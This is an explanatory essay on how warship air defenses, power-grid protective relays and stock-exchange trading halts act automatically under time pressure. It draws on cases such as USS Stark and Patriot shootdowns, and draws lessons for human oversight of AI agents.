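# Automatic authority under time pressure: what air defense modes, protective relays and trading halts teach about AI agents

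## How warships, power grids and stock exchanges act without waiting for a person

Some dangers develop faster than a person can respond, so engineers and regulators often let a machine act first. A warship's gun can fire on an incoming missile, a relay can disconnect a damaged power line, and a stock exchange can halt trading in a share whose price is moving too sharply, all without anyone's approval at that moment. People still have authority over these systems, but they exercise most of it earlier, when they set the conditions under which the machine may act.

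A system in automatic mode acts once its conditions hold, unless a person stops it. The measured condition that sets off the action is its trigger, such as a missile's speed and course, a surge of current, or a price stuck at the edge of a permitted range. Navies, utilities and exchanges have used automatic modes for decades and have long records of what went wrong. Those records now matter to people who build and use AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools to do things like run code or place orders. An agent can take many of those steps in the time a person needs to review one.

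### A gun, a relay and a trading halt at work

Phalanx is a six-barreled, 20-millimeter gun with its own radars. The U.S. Navy mounts it on ships to stop missiles that have got past every other defense. When its search radar detects an object, a computer program checks the object's speed and course and treats it as a threat if it is closing fast on the ship. A second radar then tracks the object while the gun swings toward it. In one version, according to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval guns, the program ranks the first six threats at about 9,100 meters and engages at about 3,600 meters. A missile flying at 600 miles an hour needs roughly 34 seconds to reach the ship from the longer distance and 13 from the shorter.

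Once the gun fires, its radar tracks both the missile and the outgoing rounds, and the computer uses the gap between them to correct the aim. *MK 15*, the U.S. Navy's fact file on the gun, gives the rate of fire against missiles as 4,500 rounds a minute. At that rate, a full magazine of 1,550 rounds lasts about 20 seconds. The system stops firing once it assesses that it has destroyed the target.

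Tracking and firing are separate steps, so a gun may point at an aircraft even though the conditions for firing have not been met. The War Zone's *Sailors Talk To Phalanx CIWS As It Targets A 737* describes a video in which the barrels follow an airliner passing over a ship and then drop again without firing.

A recent combat case suggests how little time the last step leaves. On January 30, 2024, Houthi militants in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile toward the Red Sea, and the American destroyer USS Gravely shot it down, according to CENTCOM (2024), the U.S. military command for the Middle East. Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) cites a senior defense official who confirmed that the ship had used its Phalanx gun. Lendon's CNN article, *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, reports an estimate by Carl Schuster,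 a former Navy captain, that the missile was about four seconds from impact when a burst of two to three seconds destroyed it. His numbers are one analyst's reconstruction, but they would fit a gun that opened fire at about a mile, since a missile at his assumed speed of 600 miles an hour crosses that distance in six seconds. Lendon does not report whether the gun was in automatic mode, or why the ship's longer-range missiles had not stopped the attack.

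On a power grid, the danger is usually a short circuit, which engineers call a fault. For example, a heavily loaded line can heat up and sag into a tree, and current then flows through the tree into the ground. The current may jump to several times its normal level while the voltage collapses. A fault that stays connected can damage equipment and, in well under a second, throw generators out of step with the rest of the grid.

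A protective relay measures current and voltage and opens a circuit breaker, a heavy switch, when it detects a fault. Instrument transformers first scale the line's current and voltage down to levels the relay can handle. The relay compares these readings with settings that an engineer entered in advance. If they match a fault, it sends a trip signal, and the breaker pulls its contacts apart and puts out the electric arc that forms between them. On a high-voltage line, detection commonly takes about one cycle of the alternating current, a sixtieth of a second in North America, and the breaker needs two or three more cycles. The line is disconnected in less than a tenth of a second, faster than most people could press a button after seeing a light.

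Relays are also meant to isolate only the faulted parts of the system, so that customers elsewhere keep their power (Tziouvaras, 2006, *Relay Performance During Major System Disturbances*). Operators in the control room monitor the whole grid and learn from an alarm that a breaker has already opened. Many breakers close again automatically after a short pause, because faults such as those caused by lightning often disappear once the current stops.

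A stock exchange acts more slowly. In the United States, computers continuously calculate a permitted price range for each listed stock, centered on a reference price that reflects trading over the previous five minutes. No trade may take place outside this range. If buying or selling pressure pushes the best available quotes to the edge of the range, a 15-second countdown starts. If new orders relieve the pressure in that time, trading continues. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute pause, and every other American exchange stops trading that stock too. Traders can enter and cancel orders during the pause. The listing exchange then matches the waiting orders in an auction, and continuous trading resumes from the auction price.

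This automatic pause in trading, set off by a price move, is called a trading halt. Traders usually call the rule a circuit breaker, after the electrical switch. Exchange staff and regulators monitor the market, but the halt does not require them to agree that the price move is a mistake or a panic. It may be neither, since a share can fall sharply because the company has lost value. The pause gives people five minutes to find out. Phalanx allows no such interval, because a burst of gunfire is over before anyone can reconsider it.

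### In the loop and on the loop

The same machine can leave very different amounts of the decision to a person. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a page from a Navy training manual, describes a manual and an automatic mode for Phalanx. In manual mode, the system identifies a threat and displays "recommend fire", and the operator fires the gun. In automatic mode, the computer program picks the target, engages it and judges the result, while an operator at a control panel can override it to break off the engagement. According to NavWeaps, later versions may have a single crew member monitoring them.

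Writers on autonomous weapons call these two arrangements having a person "in the loop", who must approve each action, and "on the loop", who watches and can veto. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former U.S. deputy secretary of defense, explains that a system with a person in the loop completes a task and then waits for the user to act, while one with a person on the loop can sense, decide and act by itself under supervision.

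The Pentagon uses slightly different terms, and it defines autonomous weapons more broadly than many readers would expect. Under its 2023 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, an autonomous weapon is one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The definition expressly includes weapons that operators can override. Phalanx in automatic mode therefore qualifies, although its designers worked half a century ago and used nothing that people would now call AI. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) matches "on the loop" to the Pentagon's operator-supervised category and "in the loop," more roughly, to its semi-autonomous one.

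Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls it a myth that American policy requires a person in the loop. Work also reads the Department of Defense's directive as requiring appropriate human judgment over the use of force and a senior review of novel systems, but not a person in the loop. The policy has, however, tied supervised autonomy to particular circumstances. The directive's first version, from 2012, allowed operator-supervised weapons to select and engage targets in defense of crewed ships and bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks," meaning attacks that come too fast or in too great a number. It did not allow these weapons to select human beings as targets.

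Whether a person is in the loop or on it can also depend on choice rather than engineering. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drone. Its maker, the defense company Anduril, has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on whether to strike.

This vocabulary doesn't fit protective relays well. Nobody approves a trip or could veto one in a twentieth of a second, so people are neither in the loop nor on it during a fault. They act before and after it, as the standard scheme of grid conditions that Tziouvaras uses shows. When the grid is on alert, for example because one line is overloaded, both manual and automatic controls work to bring it back to normal. When a fault occurs, high-speed relays and breakers are necessary. During recovery, people and automatic controls work together again to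 reconnect generators and customers.

### How the three fields got here

The first mass-produced American weapon that could steer itself to a target was the Mk-24 "Fido" torpedo. Work recounts that it entered combat in May 1943. An aircraft dropped it near a German submarine, and underwater microphones around its middle picked up the submarine's noise and guided the torpedo toward it. Because a person had already chosen the target, the torpedo only had to finish the attack.

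Air defense moved toward automation for a different reason, the number and speed of the attackers. The first push came from Japanese suicide aircraft off Okinawa in 1945, and the next from the prospect of Soviet bombers with atomic weapons. The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, was a computer network that directed the air defense of North America from the late 1950s. It combined reports from many radars into tracks of individual aircraft and showed its operators which defenses were in range. The operators gave the order to engage. Later, SAGE could send updates directly to the defending forces without a person relaying them. In 1956, the Navy began work on a smaller system of the same kind for its task forces.

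Phalanx followed once computers were small enough to fit on a gun mount. The Navy put a prototype on a ship in 1973. In 1975 it put another on an empty hulk and fired several kinds of missiles at the hulk. According to NavWeaps, the gun destroyed all of them before they reached the ship. The aircraft carrier USS Coral Sea received the first operational Phalanx in 1980.

Two larger systems arrived in the same decade. Aegis, which links a warship's radar, computers and missiles, went to sea in 1983 aboard USS Ticonderoga. Its radar can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System*. The Army introduced Patriot, a land-based missile system, at about the same time. Both have automatic modes for raids too large for their crews to handle, and both can return quickly to human control, which Work considers especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby.

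Utilities were already using electromechanical relays in the early twentieth century. In a typical design, the line's current, scaled down, runs through a coil whose magnetic field turns a metal disc against a spring. The stronger the current, the faster the disc turns, and at the end of its travel it closes a contact that trips the breaker. An engineer changes the rule for tripping by adjusting the spring or the distance the disc must travel. Relays built from transistors came into use around the 1960s. Digital relays, which sample the current and voltage many times per cycle and run calculations on the samples, reached the market in the 1980s. They can apply more elaborate rules, and they record what they measure, which helps investigators after a blackout.

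Stock exchanges were the last of the three to adopt automatic rules. On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of American share prices, fell by almost 23 percent. Some of the selling came from computer programs that sold automatically as prices fell, though economists still disagree about how much they contributed. A presidential commission recommended coordinated halts, and in 1988 the exchanges adopted rules that stopped the whole market after a large enough fall. Exchanges had long suspended trading by hand, but now everyone knew in advance how large a fall would trigger a halt. Automatic pauses for individual stocks followed only after the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when many share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes.

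### Written rules and open-ended tasks

Each of these systems can take only a few actions. Phalanx can aim, fire and stop, a relay can trip its breaker, and a trading-halt rule can pause trading in a stock. People have written down both the condition that triggers the response and the response itself, so an investigator can later check whether the condition was met and the response followed.

Even the more independent weapons in American service have had tight limits. According to Work, these weapons attack only what matches a library of approved targets, and their designers restrict how large an area they may search and for how long. Together, such limits on target, place, time and measurement make up the operating envelope, the conditions within which automatic action is allowed. The CAPTOR mine of 1979 waited on the deep ocean floor and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine.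 No person supervised it after activation, but it ignored surface ships. Much of its safety came from its location, since there were no civilian objects at that depth and friendly submarines knew where the mines were.

LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that searched for missile launchers on land, had no such advantage. It could fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles. Its developers tested it successfully, but the Pentagon declined to field it because officials worried that the risk of hitting the wrong target grew with the size of the area and the length of the search. A data link to an operator could have helped, but it would have added cost and a new weakness for an enemy to exploit.

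Suppose a company tells an AI agent to keep its website running. The agent may read error logs, rewrite code, change a setting and restart a server, in an order that nobody specified. This is open-ended autonomy, in which the instruction sets a goal but not the steps. It differs from automatic action within written rules, even if both happen without approval. The agent's owner can limit its tools and permissions but usually cannot list the sequences of steps that those tools make possible, whereas a relay engineer can list every action the relay will ever take.

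Military policy has the same problem. In a 2026 memorandum, the White House told the Pentagon to review its autonomy directive within 90 days. Just Security pointed out at the time that the existing categories have no clear place for AI systems that plan and carry out several steps in a row, because the categories depend on who selects a weapon's target.

When people cannot decide in time, they have to set an automatic system's limits beforehand, without knowing which missile, fault or price move will come. Their rules have to be right often enough across cases they can only partly foresee. With an AI agent, they can also foresee less of what the system itself will do.

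## When a deadline justifies handing over the decision

Whether people can decide in time is partly a matter of arithmetic. The response deadline is the time between the first usable sign of danger and the last moment at which action still helps. Detection, decision and action all have to fit inside it:

margin = time available − (time to detect + time to decide + time to act)

If the margin is positive with a person deciding, speed is no reason to take the decision away from them. If it is negative with a person but positive with a machine, there may be a case for automatic mode. If it is negative with either, automation will not help, and engineers need earlier warning or a system that can survive the harm.

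### The time budget for a missile

A missile that an aircraft launches from 100 nautical miles away at three times the speed of sound reaches a group of warships in about three minutes. *Battle Group Operations* (Phillips, 1981) lists what the crews must do in that time. They must detect the missile, track it, identify it as a target, judge the threat and decide whether to engage. Then they must choose a ship, send the order, lock on a radar, calculate a course, launch an interceptor and guide it to the target. If it misses, they must launch another.

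Many anti-ship missiles leave less time because they fly just above the sea, where the curve of the earth hides them from a ship's radar. A standard formula gives the distance in kilometers at which such a missile comes into view, with both heights in meters:

distance ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height)

The constant reflects the size of the earth and the way air normally bends radar waves. For an antenna at 20 meters and a missile at 5 meters, the distance is about 28 kilometers. A missile flying at 300 meters per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 92 seconds. At 900 meters per second, it takes about 31 seconds. These times are upper limits, since unusual weather or radar reflections off the water can delay detection.

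The interceptor also needs time to reach the missile. Suppose it averages 700 meters per second, must meet the missile at least 2 kilometers from the ship, and judging whether it hit takes five seconds. These are round numbers for illustration, and all times run from when the missile crosses the horizon.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Missile reaches the ship | 92 seconds | 31 seconds |
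| Latest launch, with one interceptor | 83 seconds | 26 seconds |
| Latest first launch that leaves time for a second | 71 seconds | 8 seconds |

A practiced crew has more than a minute to detect the slower missile and decide how to respond. The crew has only 26 seconds to do both for the faster missile, or 8 seconds if it wants a second chance to stop it.

Commanders do make decisions in seconds. Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, said in a 2024 CBS broadcast that his crew could see a Houthi ballistic missile one to two minutes before it arrived, and that he then had 9 to 15 seconds to choose what to do (Rev, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*). The other steps presumably took up most of the remaining time.

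### Time budgets for generators and share prices

On a power grid, there is too little time for any person to make the decision. Normally, the mechanical power a turbine supplies to a generator's rotor matches the electrical power the grid draws from the generator. When a short circuit occurs nearby, the voltage collapses and the generator can deliver almost no power. The turbine's valves cannot close quickly enough to stop it driving the rotor, so the rotor speeds up and moves ahead of those in the other generators on the grid.

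Engineers measure this lead as an angle. Once a breaker disconnects the fault, the generator can deliver power again, which slows the rotor. But the rotor is still turning too fast, so its lead keeps growing for a while. The power the generator can deliver rises until the angle reaches 90 degrees and then falls. If the lead grows too far, the grid draws less power than the turbine supplies, and the rotor speeds up again and falls out of step.

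The critical clearing time is the longest that a fault can last without this happening. To calculate it, engineers compare the energy the rotor gains during the fault with the energy it can give up afterwards. In the simplest case, where the generator delivers no power during the fault and its connection afterwards is as strong as before, the two are equal at a critical angle δc:

cos δc = (π − 2δ₀) × sin δ₀ − cos δ₀

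Here δ₀ is the starting angle in radians. The time the rotor takes to reach δc is:

t = √[4H(δc − δ₀) / (ωP)]

P is the turbine's power as a share of the generator's rating, and ω is 2π times the grid's frequency. H is how many seconds the energy stored in the spinning rotor could supply the generator's full rated output.

*Transient Stability*, a chapter from an Indian engineering course by NPTEL, gives the example of a generator running at 90% of its rating with a starting rotor angle of 23.96 degrees. The generator stays in step with the grid only if a fault is cleared before the rotor angle passes about 89 degrees. If the generator's inertia constant is 4 seconds and the grid runs at 50 hertz, the rotor reaches that angle in about a quarter of a second. A relay and breaker can clear the fault in less than half that time, while a person would need nearly all of it just to react.

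A fast fall in a share price lasts seconds to minutes. Its deadline is less sharp than that of a generator, which either stays in step or doesn't, because the harm grows gradually as each further second of disorderly trading adds more bad trades. Exchanges can also undo part of the harm. After the 2010 flash crash, they canceled many of the most extreme trades.

Suppose a share falls 10 percent in two minutes. A supervisor might notice after 20 seconds and stop trading on one exchange a few seconds later. But finding out whether bad news explains the fall could take several minutes, and the other exchanges would keep trading until their own staff agreed to stop. A person may therefore have time to see that a price is moving unusually fast, but not to find out whether it is wrong. The trading-halt rule automates only the first judgment, that the price is moving unusually fast.

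### The argument for delegating

A time budget shows whether a person can decide in time. Whether a machine should then act is a further question, and the argument that it should has four premises:

1. Harm arrives before a person can decide.
2. Nobody can lengthen the deadline or decide about this particular danger earlier.
3. The trigger is accurate enough in the conditions expected.
4. Errors by the automatic system cost less than acting too late.

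If all four hold, people should delegate this action, in these conditions, while they last.

The captain of the Mason showed that a trained officer with a rehearsed crew can meet a deadline of seconds, so a short deadline does not by itself establish the first premise. But his 9 to 15 seconds were for one missile, and Phillips expected a large raid to require several dozen engagements at once. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, treats the matter as empirical. She gives ship self-defense as an example of a task that may go less well with a person in the loop, and argues that where it does, keeping the person there is hard to justify on safety grounds. On this view, the first premise needs to be tested with real crews and equipment.

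The second premise is easier to dispute, because people partly choose their deadlines. Navies lengthen theirs by defending in layers. In the scheme Phillips describes, aircraft meet attackers 100 to 300 nautical miles out, longer-range missiles cover the zone from 100 miles down to 2, and self-defense weapons work within 5. American destroyers had stopped earlier Houthi missiles at eight miles or more, according to officials cited in *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* (Altman, 2024). A missile flying at 600 miles an hour takes 48 seconds to cover eight miles, about eight times as long as USS Gravely's gun had.

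A higher radar also gives more warning, and the National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) recommends airborne radars or networks of sensors to see past the horizon. By the formula above, a radar on an aircraft at 3,000 meters could detect the same low missile about 235 kilometers away. That would give the ship 13 minutes of warning for the slower missile and more than four for the faster one, but the ship would still need a weapon that could hit a target beyond its own horizon.

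These measures cost money and can fail, as the Gravely's outer defenses did. Some deadlines also stay too short after every reasonable effort to extend them. If the generator in the worked example ran at 0.5 of its rating instead of 0.9, its critical clearing time would rise from about 0.25 to 0.42 seconds. The utility would give up almost half of the generator's output and still have no time to consult an operator. The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second, which protects some traders from faster rivals but is too short for a human decision. A trading halt does give people time to decide, and is an automatic action meant for that purpose.

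People can also decide in advance, but only about kinds of danger. Davidovic points out that the commander of an Aegis ship can choose different levels of autonomy for different expected threats. The commander uses real judgment in making that choice, but without seeing the particular missile.

That makes the third premise important, but it may not hold, because the data are often poor in situations that call for speed. *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (Whitely, 2001) notes that many naval missions are peacekeeping ones, in which an attacker can hide among ordinary local air traffic. A trigger that works well on a test range may do much worse there. But a person in a hurry would have the same poor data, so the machine should be compared with that person, not with someone who has time to investigate. The premise also covers only the expected conditions. An engineer can usually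 set a relay to separate a nearby short circuit from normal load with confidence, because the current is several times higher. A ship's crew may be able to set a trigger for fast, low objects with similar confidence in an empty ocean, but not near an airport.

The fourth premise compares harms that often fall on different people. An automatic gun protects its crew, but a mistaken burst may kill the passengers of a passing aircraft, who never agreed to that risk. Even if one counts only lives, whether automatic fire is justified depends on how often the alarm is real. If acting in time would save 40 people and acting wrongly would kill 200, automatic fire saves lives on balance only when more than five in six alarms are real. That share depends on how many friendly aircraft are present for each hostile one, a ratio that mattered greatly for Patriot missile crews in Iraq in 2003.

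Automatic action may still be justified despite these figures, but they are a reason to delegate the least harmful action that would work. Warships can launch chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that draws a radar-guided missile away. A mistaken launch wastes a cartridge, so the fourth premise holds for chaff even when false alarms are common. It also holds for most trading halts, since a needless halt delays trading by a few minutes.

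Even a sound argument for delegating a decision in an emergency applies only while the emergency lasts, but the authority often outlasts it. An officer who turns automatic mode off may be blamed for the next attack, while leaving it on seems harmless until something goes wrong. One remedy is to give the authority an end date or a geographical limit, so that it lapses unless someone renews it. Protective relays need no such limit, because a fault can occur at any time.

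### USS Stark

On the evening of May 17, 1987, during the Iran–Iraq War, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. The ship fired no weapons, and its Phalanx gun stayed in standby throughout the attack, according to the formal investigation (U.S. Navy, 2018). The sequence below draws on that investigation and a 1988 analysis from the U.S. Naval Institute. All times are approximate, and distances are in nautical miles.

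| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:58 p.m. | The Stark's radar picks up the fighter 70 miles away. |
| 9:03 | At 43 miles, a radar operator asks to send a standard warning. The officer in charge answers, "No, wait." |
| 9:05 | At 32.5 miles, the fighter turns toward the ship. Nobody in the ship's combat center notices. |
| 9:07 | The fighter fires its first missile. The officer notices the turn. |
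| 9:08 | The fighter fires again. The crew radios the pilot and arms the chaff launchers. |
| 9:09 | The first missile hits, and the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later. |

The first hit came about 11 minutes after radar contact and about four minutes after the fighter turned. Whitely reads the attack as proof of the need for "instant response." That is true of the last minute, but for most of the encounter a person had time to decide, so the first premise was false. Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, the officer in charge, had the authority to prepare the ship's defenses and expected the fighter to fly past harmlessly. By the time he acted, the Phalanx operator had been away from his post for more than 15 minutes. The ensign who was to take over the weapons console found the ship's second-in-command sitting at it and had to ask him to move.

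In the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, the captain, Glenn Brindel, said he did not routinely use automatic mode because the gun might then shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. Industry sources questioned this in the same newspaper's *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*, noting that a crew can program the system to look only for objects moving at a missile's speed. That setting would have ruled out slow aircraft, but not necessarily fighters, which can match an Exocet's speed of about 600 miles an hour.

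Brindel's caution was therefore reasonable on a routine patrol among friendly aircraft, when the third and fourth premises were doubtful. It was much less reasonable once a fighter had turned toward the ship from inside the Exocet's nominal range of 38 nautical miles. He told reporters that the crew was switching the gun from manual to automatic when the first missile hit, but the investigation, which took testimony from the watch team, found that nobody had even put it in manual mode.

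The Stark's crew needed to ready the gun well before the missile came close, whichever mode they chose. Automatic mode would have removed the need for a decision in the last seconds, but someone still had to turn it on. Handing over a decision therefore has its own deadline, which passed on the Stark while the people in charge still thought they had nothing to decide.

Automatic mode might not have saved the ship. The missiles came in near the edge of the arc the gun could cover, and the crew never turned the ship to give the gun a clear shot. A badly connected wire had also caused the gun to intermittently fail one of its system tests, and the crew had not test-fired it since March 22.

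Three days before the attack, another Iraqi Mirage approached the destroyer USS Coontz. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the crew requested identification by radio when the fighter came within 39 miles. While they waited for an answer, they turned the ship broadside, put a missile on its launcher and armed the chaff. The fighter never turned toward them. The pilot may never have intended to attack, so the episode does not prove that these steps deterred him. But the steps took little time, and the crew could have reversed all of them if the aircraft had proved harmless.

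After the attack on the Stark, the Navy changed its rules of engagement in the region and worked on shortening the steps between detection and firing. In 1993, engineers demonstrated a quick-reaction system aboard USS Whidbey Island that combined measurements from several sensors and helped assign weapons to targets. It became the Ship Self-Defense System. Whitely explains that its operators enter the conditions for semi-automatic and automatic engagement in advance.

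## Rules loaded in advance: air defense

Crews of Aegis warships also set their conditions for firing in advance. They use doctrine statements, which are rules for how the combat system will treat any contact (an object the ship's sensors are tracking) that meets stated criteria. These statements control three of the main Aegis computer programs: the one that runs the radar, the one that evaluates contacts, and the one that manages the weapons.

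The practice extends beyond Aegis. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for combat-system manuals, requires the manuals to cover how crews enter doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions" to threats. The manuals must also include each weapon's reaction time, the space in which it can hit a target, and the directions in which it may not fire.

### Four settings on an Aegis ship

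A doctrine statement specifies which contacts it covers, and a separate setting determines how much the computer may do about them. Paul Scharre, who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, describes four settings in his 2018 book *Army of None*.

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the contact | Directs the engagement |
| Semi-Auto | Also works out how to hit it | Decides whether to fire |
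| Auto-SM | Handles more of the engagement | Must still act before a missile leaves the ship |
| Auto-Special | Handles the whole engagement, including firing | Can stop it |

SM stands for Standard Missile, the ship's main air defense weapon. Despite its name, Auto-SM keeps a person in the loop, which means someone must approve before the ship fires. Only Auto-Special puts the crew on the loop, which means the system fires without approval unless they veto it. A commander can allow Auto-Special for one kind of threat and require approval for the rest.

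Little information about these settings is public. The Navy specification mentions manual, semiautomatic and automatic ways of assigning a weapon to a threat, which fits Scharre's account but is less detailed. The criteria that crews load are secret.

Even with automatic engagement switched on, people may still control whether a ship can fire. *Weapon Posture 1*, an undated Navy training slide hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, describes a state of readiness in which the crew has installed the firing devices and the commander may allow automatic tracking and engagement. The ship still cannot fire until operators take a few more steps to change the system's mode.

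### One rule and three contacts

A doctrine statement can set limits on a contact's identity, speed, altitude, range and sector, meaning its direction from the ship. Here is an invented one for low-flying missiles:

> IF the contact's identity is not "friend"
> AND its speed is above 250 meters per second
> AND its altitude is below 300 meters
> AND its range is under 30 kilometers
> AND its bearing from the ship is between 30 and 120 degrees
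> THEN fire, unless an operator stops the engagement.

Suppose three contacts appear to the east of the ship. One is a friendly jet, which identifies itself by replying correctly to the ship's signal in a coded radio exchange called IFF (identification friend or foe).

| | Anti-ship missile | Airliner | Friendly jet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Unknown | Unknown | Friend |
| Speed | 300 m/s | 270 m/s | 280 m/s |
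| Altitude | 5 m | 10,500 m | 150 m |
| Range | 25 km | 25 km | 25 km |
| Bearing | 75° | 75° | 75° |
| Result | Fire | Do not fire | Do not fire |

The missile meets every condition. A strong tailwind has pushed the airliner above the minimum speed, so it meets every condition except altitude. It will drop below 300 meters before landing, but by then it will have slowed to perhaps 80 meters per second. An airliner on a normal flight is never both low and fast, so the two limits together protect it for the whole flight, as long as the radar measures speed and altitude correctly.

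Only the IFF reply protects the friendly jet. If its transponder fails, or its crew has loaded yesterday's code, the rule applies to the jet just as it does to the missile. The commander can add a second safeguard by sending returning aircraft through a corridor to the west, outside the rule's sector. A jet with a dead transponder is then safe if its pilot keeps to the corridor, but an attacker who learns where the corridor is can use it too.

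Each limit that spares harmless aircraft also lets some weapons through. A drone flying at 50 meters per second is too slow for this rule, and a missile that dives from high altitude is too high until the last seconds of its flight. The crew could write another statement for drones, but it would also match helicopters and light aircraft. Manual control would suit that statement better, because a drone at that speed takes ten minutes to cover 30 kilometers, which gives the crew time to decide.

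None of the five conditions refers to what a pilot intends, although military rules of engagement, the orders on when forces may fight, often depend on hostile intent. Sanders (2009), in *Rules of Engagement Policies Automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System*, proposed putting those orders into software too. He argued that missile defense leaves people time only to override, so the computer should check and enforce the rules. His thesis doesn't test the design. Ballistic missiles are also an easy case, because nobody launches one toward a city or a ship by accident. With aircraft, a programmer would have to replace intent with something a radar can measure, such as speed or course. Those measurements would have been much the same for the Iraqi fighters that approached the Coontz and the Stark until one of them turned. People misread intent too, as the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes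 did when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

Written rules do make mistakes easier to trace. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that Aegis and Patriot run on fixed if-then code, so engineers can work out afterwards why an input led to a launch. They usually cannot do this with a machine-learning model, which learns its own criteria from examples. If such a model supplied the identity in the first line of the invented rule, the rule's wording would stay the same, but nobody could fully check one of its five conditions.

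### Patriot's automatic mode

Crews of the Army's Patriot missile system have a coarser choice, between two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can abort a missile in flight.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a defense against nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once people gave Safeguard permission to start, its computer fought most of the battle. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. The semi-automatic mode seemed to him a modest step beyond Hawk, the Army's previous system, but the automatic mode was so different that he asked an engineer at the main contractor where its logic had come from. The engineer said the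 company had adapted it from Safeguard.

The story rests on one engineer's remark, which Hawley reported many years later, but Hawley's main criticism would hold wherever the code came from. Safeguard was meant to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit, and a missed warhead could destroy a city. Patriot works in lower, more crowded air, where the computer is much more likely to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. An automatic mode that made sense for Safeguard could therefore be reckless for Patriot, even with identical software.

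Patriot's automatic mode also gave operators few "decision leverage points," Hawley's term for places in the engagement process where they could influence what the computer did next. He describes the mode as mostly all or nothing. A crew's main option in that mode was to stop an engagement already under way, whereas an Aegis commander can limit automatic fire to one kind of contact in one sector.

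Early studies, including Hawley's, found that Patriot's automatic mode could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous aircraft. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army initially instructed crews not to use the mode. It stayed in the system because it was available and might help in a major war with the Soviet Union.

Crews dropped that limit in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles during the Gulf War. Approving each step by hand took too long, so they switched to automatic. Hawley heard anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot hit none, and the Army came to trust the mode. In 1992 he warned in an unpublished paper that this trust was misplaced. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18.

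After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which directs Patriot units in combat, barred them from firing without its approval, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get approval, so in Hawley's view the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so the order's effect was never tested. The restriction was still in place when he wrote in 2017. Hawley supports automatic fire against large missile raids, but he objects to using it in places it wasn't designed for, with crews whose training the Army had cut.

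### What American policy requires

The Department of Defense sets general limits on such weapons in Directive 3000.09, which it last revised in January 2023. A weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment." A weapon that cannot complete its attack within the time and area they intended must break off or get further input from an operator. Operators must be able to see what the system is doing and have a clear procedure for switching its functions on and off.

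Time and area limits on automatic operation contain the harm when nobody intervenes. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, defines a system's damage potential as the harm it could do between when it starts to fail and when a person corrects it. In the worst case, an autonomous weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. An operator who notices the failure quickly can shorten that interval, but a time limit ends it even if the operator notices nothing.

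The directive also requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against time-critical or saturation attacks are exempt from this review if they target only equipment, such as missiles. The 2023 version extends the exemption to weapons defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's other requirements, including those for testing, training and human judgment.

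A weapon counts as supervised only if its operator can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur." With a gun like Phalanx, an operator who sees a mistaken burst of two or three seconds begin will probably be too late to do this, so the best time to intervene is while the gun is still turning toward its target.

Directive 3000.09 excludes several kinds of system, including mines and autonomous tools for cyberspace operations. It would therefore not cover the CAPTOR mine today, and a military AI agent that broke into computer networks would not need approval under it.

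The policy does not require a person in the loop, though even senior American officials repeat the myth that it does. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office wrote the 2023 version, explains that the office left the phrase out deliberately. His example is a future air-to-air missile that searches for its own target after launch and that nobody can recall. In his view, people have exercised judgment because a commander authorized the use of force and a pilot fired the missile, even though neither chose the particular aircraft it hits. The US promise to keep a person in the loop for nuclear weapons comes from a separate document, the 2022 review of nuclear policy.

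However, if a decision before launch is enough, "appropriate" judgment could mean very little in practice. Hawley saw this happen with an earlier requirement that air defense systems remain under "positive human control." Nobody had clearly defined the term, and developers and users considered the requirement met even when someone did little more than sit at the console. The current directive is more specific about testing and controls, but it also does not define how much judgment is appropriate.

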